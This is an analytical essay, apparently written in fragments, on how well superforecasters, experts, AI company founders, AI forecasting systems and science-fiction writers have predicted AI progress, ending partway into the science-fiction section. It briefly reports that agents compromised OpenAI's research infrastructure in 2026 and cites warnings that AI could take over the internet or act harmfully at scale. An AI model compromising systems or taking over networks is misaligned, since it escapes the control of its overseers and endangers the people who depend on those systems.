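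The superforecasters made up for their weaker AI forecasts with better ones about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' lead may therefore partly reflect specialists' general optimism about their own subject.

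One superforecaster's reasoning may explain why his colleagues lean the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because regulators and physical obstacles delay the use of each new capability. The comparison is sensible for driverless taxis, which need permission city by city, but less useful for predicting scores on benchmarks such as mathematics tests, which don't require regulatory approval.

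Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a war that never comes loses a little accuracy, while the no-change rule loses none. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

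The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks were all close to zero. The AI experts' better record on benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer their 3% estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38%. But this is a weak test of the connection, because there were only 38 questions, only some of them were about AI, and the participants differed so little in accuracy. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

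The XPT ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives this as a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on AI, and adds that they knew little about the subject and made very inaccurate forecasts of computing power. Forecasts from 2025 suggest that superforecasters continued to underestimate AI after seeing ChatGPT, so the tournament's timing was probably not the only problem.

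### Company leaders, researchers and a scorecard from 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected to happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

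Todd's evidence on the other groups comes largely from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025. Most LEAP forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete three-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate, as measured by METR, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

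He also scored his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that the best AI system would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Of the five formal forecasts he counted, three were within his ranges and two were much too low.

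Todd blames his errors partly on expecting linear growth in benchmark scores, which can grow exponentially. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months will reach 32% in two years, but someone who sees the first doubling and expects two more points every six months will predict 10%. He had also placed many of his forecasts halfway between the slow trend of earlier years and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued.

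Company leaders look much worse on a different set of forecasts. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades 12 public predictions, selected as the loudest. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. Three of the four failures were claims about 2025 by Amodei, Musk and Altman, and the other was Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Loud predictions are probably more extreme than typical ones, and five are too few to rank anybody.

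The ledger and Todd also treat lateness differently. If an executive says something will happen by December and it happens the following June, the ledger records a failure, while Todd considers the executive slightly too optimistic. His method is better for judging whether a person understands the direction and rough speed of progress, but the ledger's may be more useful to a hospital or ministry that has to plan around the date. Todd's rule of thumb lets an event take up to three times as long as predicted. This leeway matters little for a six-month prediction, but a leader who promised AGI in five years could be ten years late and still satisfy the rule.

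Another weakness of Todd's comparison is that the groups did not answer the same questions. LEAP's panellists had to answer the organisers' questions, while company leaders chose what to predict and how precisely to word it, and could avoid subjects they were unsure about. A fair comparison would require the leaders to answer LEAP's questionnaire.

He also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that the companies were nearly right helps his case, and someone who thinks AGI may be close can easily admit to having been too cautious. But LEAP recorded his forecasts before the events, and he published the bad ones along with the good.

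One prominent group overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In February 2026, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75% on preliminary data. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions, since averaging them individually instead of by category already gave 75% in February.

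Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

This evidence concerns capabilities and sales, on which optimists did well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania credits the industry with predicting that AI would improve very quickly but asks where the promised transformation is. Altman similarly told a conference that his technological forecasts were roughly right but his social and economic ones were not, Thubron reports in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*.

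### A group whose median did well

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and social media, and about three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed their results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, compared with 2047 in the large survey of researchers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

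| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
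| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two benchmarks. It was far more accurate than the LEAP panel's forecasts. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Months earlier, the median respondent to this survey had predicted 40% by the end of 2025.

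Late respondents had less left to predict. The survey stayed open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. The median also does not show individual errors, as was the case in the XPT. The median of 421 people's forecasts can be accurate even if most of the forecasts are much too high or much too low.

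The group's median revenue forecast was nearly 50% too low, even though few people expected more from AI than its members did. Part of the error came from the survey, whose starting total used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below actual revenue. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

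Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how relevant those scores are to AGI, so even a good record of predicting benchmark scores may not settle whose AGI date to believe.

### The Millennium Prize problems

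The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve another. In *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

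Optimists on the panel often cited Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or 18 months. This later turned out to be the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

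On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working together, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that they proved a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth outside force can reach a point where the equations fail. It also reports that a computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The agents took 88 hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who published related results the same day with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said OpenAI had taken up the problem only after hearing about their work. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations false.

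On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step, according to Understanding AI. AI had now solved two of the problems more than a year before LEAP's first deadline.

Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. His outer limit was July 2026, and the proof came about two months later. But he had been talking about his own company's project, and OpenAI found the proof first. His inside knowledge of Google DeepMind's project did not extend to what 10,000 agents at OpenAI would do. He may have seen earlier than most people that such problems were coming within AI's reach, or he may have been lucky that a competitor succeeded close to his date. As late as June 2026, *The million-dollar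 race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) described new results that seemed to favour a more human approach to the problem.

The Clay president's statement had no date or probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It may have fairly described the AI systems of June 2025, but it was a badly misleading guide to the next 15 months, even though it came from the head of the institute that set the problems. The forecast required knowing both how hard the problems were and how quickly AI was improving, and an authority on mathematics could be expected to know only the first. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, among the most respected living mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

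Academic AI researchers did no better. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, as "pure fantasy". One success does not establish that Schmidt is a good forecaster, but his forecast and Marcus's dismissal should both count when judging their track records.

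LEAP's 10% is harder to judge, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. It was also close to the historical rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, which gives about a 9% chance that someone would solve another problem in the roughly 28 months to the end of 2027. Several panellists with low forecasts cited this history. Some also pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so part of their doubt was about official recognition rather than what AI could prove.

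Even so, the result should shift some trust toward the optimists. When an event happens, it favors a forecaster who gave it 50% over one who gave it 10% by a factor of five. A quarter of LEAP's experts had given at least 50% for 2030, a large minority that a reader would miss by looking only at the median. The panel's other misses on mathematics and programming were in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, though all the misses may have the same cause.

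The Forecasting Research Institute then asked superforecasters how likely it was that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they again said 10%. If 10% had been the right probability for both events and the events had been independent, the chance of both happening would have been only 1%. They were not independent, because the same rapid progress produced both proofs, but that is also a reason forecasters should have raised their estimate for the second after seeing the first.

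### AI systems as forecasters

If a good track record is enough to make a forecaster worth consulting, some AI systems now qualify. In September 2026 a system became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

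The winners and their rivals use the same kind of language model as ordinary chatbots, but their developers add further steps. A system may break a question into smaller ones, search the news for each, produce forecasts with several models and have another model weigh their reasoning. Developers can also test a system on a past event, giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and try again. Human forecasters cannot practice this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

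Professional forecasters were only slightly ahead of the best AI systems in one direct comparison. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time, so the result was effectively a tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding more forecasters does not help if most of them are weak.

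The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found much the same on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, though he works with Preseen, which builds such systems.

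Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has the opposite interest. Before the July result, it argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far favoured AI because they were short-term and rich in data, while those needing longer-range judgment were still open. The scores have since shifted in AI's favour, but the objection still applies to AI systems' forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because these systems have no more experience of 30-year forecasts than superforecasters have.

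It is also unclear how well AI systems answer the questions that governments most need to ask, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, but they expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

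## How reliable are company founders' forecasts?

Company founders forecast the progress of systems they are building, so they know things outsiders don't and have some control over whether their forecasts come true. They also gain more than most people if the public believes them. Todd found that company leaders had foreseen recent progress better than other groups, but several have badly missed their best-known deadlines.

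### What founders know

A founder can see how a new model performs months before anyone outside the company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR similar access, inviting it to study internal data that included test scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 staff for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

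In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one sudden jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The unreleased models undermined that argument. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, but people inside the companies had been warning of one. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have given those warnings more weight.

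Insiders were right that research was speeding up, but their estimates of how much are harder to trust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that each engineer was producing about eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with an AI model as they could have without one. By the time of METR's study, users of the best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

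None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Suppose coding takes up 60% of a research project, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 + 60/8 = 47.5 days, so the research goes only about twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR used more careful economic models and estimated that eight times as much code had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code was as good as before (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed.

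People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but staff polls still depend on the same kind of self-assessment.

The public cannot check most of METR's work because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the report was published. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the report harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of the founders. METR has less reason to exaggerate,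 since it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Founders also know how much their companies plan to spend. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Musk's SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If progress depends mainly on computing power, these commitments are among the most useful facts a forecaster can have, and insiders know them before anyone else.

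### Forecasts that founders help to fulfil

On 28 October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the company had refocused its entire research operation on this goal by March 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built its "automated research intern" on time.

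When a founder predicts a product's release date, the date is partly a plan, because the founder can assign staff and computers to meet it. This makes founders worth listening to about what their own companies will do in the next year. Meeting such a date is much weaker evidence that they can forecast things they do not control, such as a rival's discoveries or how employers will behave.

OpenAI also decided what would count as success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) criticizes the company for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and judging the result itself. OpenAI defined an intern as an AI system that could do clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Six months earlier, AI Productivity had described the promise more ambitiously, as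 a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries.

OpenAI's published evidence is suggestive. In mid-August its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so OpenAI probably did hit its target, but the target was vague. The forecast would have been more impressive if OpenAI had published a precise test in October 2025 and let someone else run it.

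Founders can also delay what they have predicted. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies do as he asks, some of his forecasts may fail because people took them seriously, and scoring those as ordinary mistakes would be unfair.

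### Reasons to exaggerate

A founder's forecasts can affect what the company is worth. In 2022 Musk said that solving self-driving was "the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". An investor who expects driverless cars next year will pay more for Tesla shares than one who expects them in 2040. Engineers with a choice of employers may also prefer a company that seems close to a breakthrough. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reports that Altman announced his research deadlines on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital.

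Founders can gain financially by overstating their confidence, because investors do not pay them according to the accuracy of their forecasts. A founder who privately sees a 30% chance of finishing a product within two years can expect a much worse Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, by saying 90%. But the bolder forecast may raise more money, which the company will have spent by the time the forecast fails.

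An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a forecast but not to dismiss it, because some of the forecasts that helped companies raise money also came true. Futurism (2026) goes too far in concluding from these incentives that technology executives are "desperate PR men" with no valuable insights to share.

Managers can be overconfident without meaning to mislead. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed quarterly surveys of American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also gave a low figure, which the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures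 80% of the time.

The actual stock market return fell within the executives' 80% confidence ranges in 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts. Even in the calmest quarters, the figure was 59%. The average executive's range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. The ranges for ten-year forecasts were also too narrow, though less severely.

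Ben-David and colleagues distinguish overprecision from optimism. An optimist expects too much on average, while an overprecise forecaster gives too narrow a range, whether the forecast is optimistic or pessimistic. A founder who says that AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2028 may be making both errors.

The study is a limited guide to AI founders. Its subjects were mostly finance chiefs forecasting a market that hardly anyone can predict, and only 5% to 8% of those invited to a typical survey replied. But executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, where they had inside knowledge. Other researchers found similar overconfidence among Japanese chief executives. Founders may well be worse forecasters than finance chiefs, because people with a realistic view of a start-up's chances are less likely to found one.

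### What Musk, Altman and Amodei predicted

Musk has a long record of missed dates for self-driving cars. In December 2015 he predicted "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In April 2019 he said Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year. Tesla began carrying passengers in a small number of robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor each car. Even on the generous assumption that this counts as complete autonomy, it took almost five times as long as he predicted in 2015.

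Outsiders who wanted inside knowledge of Tesla would have done better to ask Elon Musk's staff than Musk himself. In March 2021, California's vehicle regulator asked a senior Tesla engineer about Musk's latest claims. According to the regulator's notes, the engineer said that the claims did not match "engineering reality" and that the cars still needed a driver's constant supervision.

In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The AI Forecast Ledger records this as a miss, although "smarter" has no agreed test, and AI systems were already better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, and would be no later than 2027. His latest date had slipped by 24 months in the 22 months between the two forecasts. Forecasts that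 always place an event a year or two away do not help anyone work out when it will happen, even if one of them eventually proves right.

Altman hedged more. In January 2025 he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes this forecast almost impossible to refute, but the ledger counts it as a miss. Its first part, that agents would join the workforce, was reasonably accurate, since many programmers were working with AI agents by the end of 2025. There was much less evidence outside software for the second part, that agents would materially change what companies produce.

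Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, made a bolder forecast in April 2025. He told the news site Axios that AI employees with their own memories, job roles and company passwords would start working in large companies within a year. A year later, the website Futurism wrote that he had been "dead wrong".

Amodei's forecast is the most useful of these for comparing ways to score forecasts. In March 2025 he said the world was "three to six months" from a point "where AI is writing 90% of the code", and that AI might be writing essentially all of it within a year.

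### One forecast under three rules

Amodei was wrong if he is held strictly to his date, because AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by September 2025. A more lenient judge could apply Todd's rule of thumb that six months in a leader's forecast can mean up to 18, which extends the deadline to September 2026. The most lenient judge would ignore the date and ask only whether AI's share of the code rose sharply.

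Amodei also didn't specify whose code he meant. He was discussing the future of programmers in general, so he probably meant everyone's. Nobody has a reliable count of AI's share of all code, but Anthropic has published figures for its own. According to Tom's Hardware, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder put the share at over 90% in its headline about the same report.

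| Rule | All code | Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| 90% by September 2025 | Wrong | Wrong, on the company's later figures |
| 90% by September 2026 | Probably wrong | Right or nearly right, depending on the measure |
| A large increase, with no date | Right | Right |

Anthropic's figures also make it hard to accept Amodei's claim in October 2025 that the forecast had already come true within the company. If AI was writing 90% of its code that autumn, Anthropic should have been able to report a figure higher than 80% the following May.

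The rule for deciding whether a forecast came true can affect a forecaster's score more than anything else. Amodei gave no probability, but suppose "I think" meant 80%. His Brier score, where lower is better, would be (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the forecast counts as wrong and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, one-sixteenth as high, if it counts as right.

The third rule is too easy to satisfy. Someone who predicted in March 2025 that AI would write a fifth of all code by 2035 would also have been right about the direction, but would have given an employer a very poor idea of what was coming. It is better to compare how far off different people were. Suppose AI was writing 90% of the code at some software company 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had allowed six months at most, so he was out by a factor of three, while a sceptic who had said ten years would have been out by a factor of almost seven.

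In the ledger, Amodei's forecast would have counted as wrong in 2025, but the sceptic's would have stayed open until someone could show that the company had reached 90%. Claims with the shortest deadlines tend to be settled first, and they are also the most likely to have predicted events too soon. The ledger's open claims include two whose deadlines have not passed, Hassabis's prediction of AGI in five to ten years and a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that AI will pass every human test by 2029.

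A company leader can miss every deadline and still be closer to the truth than people who expected much less progress. That is why 80,000 Hours can describe company leaders as historically too optimistic but also among the people who have been most right about recent progress. Whether leaders were closer than others depends on the question, however. Someone who said in 2015 that self-driving cars were 15 years away would have been closer than Musk.

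### Softer words about jobs

Amodei's forecast about employment is still open, since its five-year window ends in May 2030. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate "half of all entry-level white collar jobs in the next 1–5 years", as he put it in a later essay. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* leaves out "entry-level" and says he called half of all white-collar jobs at risk. That is a far larger claim, so anyone who graded his forecast from such a summary would be grading something he had not said.

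By May 2026 Altman and Amodei both sounded calmer. Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Amodei now described automation as a way to make workers more productive. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone can concentrate on the other 10% and get ten times as much done.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Decoder suggests that the timing was not a coincidence. Bold predictions about AI's abilities may attract investors, but predictions of mass unemployment can also lead to regulation, new taxes and angry voters. Incentives can therefore make a founder's forecasts too low as well as too high. They may also have affected Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026. METR found that the report understated how much the company's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic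 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The other explanation is that Altman and Amodei learned from the evidence. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Another study found that programmers, writers and others in exposed jobs began struggling before ChatGPT existed. Altman gave this kind of reason, comparing what he had expected with what had happened, and good forecasters are supposed to change their minds when the two differ.

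The two explanations are hard to separate because the disappointing evidence and the preparations for the share sales came at the same time. Amodei's later behaviour counts somewhat against the cynical explanation. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus, he warned that AI might soon be able to take over the internet and asked the industry to slow down. A leader who only wanted to calm investors would be unlikely to do that. Amodei's current estimate of the chance that half of entry-level office jobs will be lost by 2030 would also help. If he has learned from the evidence, he should be able to give a lower number than before.

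His new argument also depends on economics more than on AI. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy three times as much, the company needs 30% of its former staff. A founder may know how well the next model will write code and still not know how much more customers will buy.

In May 2026, Altman made a similar distinction, saying that the industry had been roughly right about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. The claim about technology holds for OpenAI's forecast of a research intern and, allowing for some lateness, for Amodei's forecast about code. It doesn't hold for Musk, who is also part of the industry and whose two forecasts were both about technology.

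Leaders of AI companies seem to have overestimated AI's effect on jobs so far, but not how much customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In the same article, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo says that AI has delivered no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector. Founders seem to know much more about what they can sell than about what happens after customers buy it.

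Altman's concession was also a convenient one. It withdrew the predictions that alarm the public and kept the ones that make OpenAI valuable.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Founders have more freedom to speculate about the future in an interview than in a prospectus, because American law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Listed companies have legal protection for many statements about the future, but it does not cover a first sale of shares. Anthropic published its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quote passages on some of the subjects that Amodei had discussed in public. The Hindustan Times quotes the passage on the economy.

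| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI out of control | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Jobs | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude" |
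| Code | AI will write 90% of it within three to six months | AI writes "a large and growing share of our code" |

Anthropic kept all four subjects but gave no date or probability in any of these passages. Even if Amodei believed his numbers, a lawyer would advise leaving them out, because a missed date might give shareholders grounds to sue. Their absence therefore doesn't show that he never believed them.

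The warnings, too, reflect legal incentives as well as belief. Shareholders can sue over a danger the company failed to mention, but they have little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic still went further than most. Its list of risks fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%, compared with at most 15% of the prospectus SpaceX published earlier in the year.

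Anthropic's IPO filing also describes AI's risks mainly as risks to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks everyone else faces. When Anthropic discusses a runaway AI, for example, it explains that an accident could damage its reputation and lead to new regulation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz finds the company's account of the danger much milder than its statements elsewhere and thinks it wanted to look as much like a normal business as possible.

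The prospectus is most informative about what the founders are doing. By Mowshowitz's reading, their central plan is to have AI improve AI, and they expect to lose to rivals if they fail. He puts their commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. People who privately expected slow progress would be unlikely to sign such contracts, so the founders probably believe what they say about the technology, but they could still be wrong. Ben-David and colleagues found some evidence that executives with the most overconfident forecasts also invested and borrowed more.

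## How well have science-fiction writers foreseen AI?

Novelists who write about thinking machines have no product to launch or shareholders to mislead, but they do need readers, and what readers enjoy is a poor guide to what will happen. Some of the best-known science-fiction writers have also given their own views about the future in essays, talks and magazine articles. Only this nonfiction is a fair test of their foresight.

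### Stories and forecasts

Unlike a forecaster, a novelist doesn't claim that the events in a story will happen, so the same writer can ruin civilisation in one book and perfect it in the next without contradiction. Critics still judge stories as predictions. In 2000, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* treated HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as Arthur C. Clarke's prediction for the following year, and noted that nothing like it was close.

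Clarke, who wrote the film with its director, Stanley Kubrick, had partly invited this. In the 1999 edition of his book *Profiles of the Future*, which Arsov (2025) transcribes at length in *Quotes*, he admitted that even 1992 had once seemed a reasonable date for such a machine. He had thought the scene in which HAL reads the astronauts' lips somewhat improbable, but by 1999 researchers were working hard on computer lip-reading. The audience could not tell from the film which of these ideas Clarke believed and which he doubted.

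Scoring stories as forecasts also lets writers remember their correct predictions and forget the rest. Clarke was pleased that his first novel, written in 1947, correctly predicted that a rocket would first hit the Moon in 1959. But the same novel put people in orbit in 1970 and on the Moon in 1978, each nine years after the real event. Isaac Asimov, who wrote the best-known stories about robots, said he had no gift for prediction. According to Big Issue, his favourite evidence was a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

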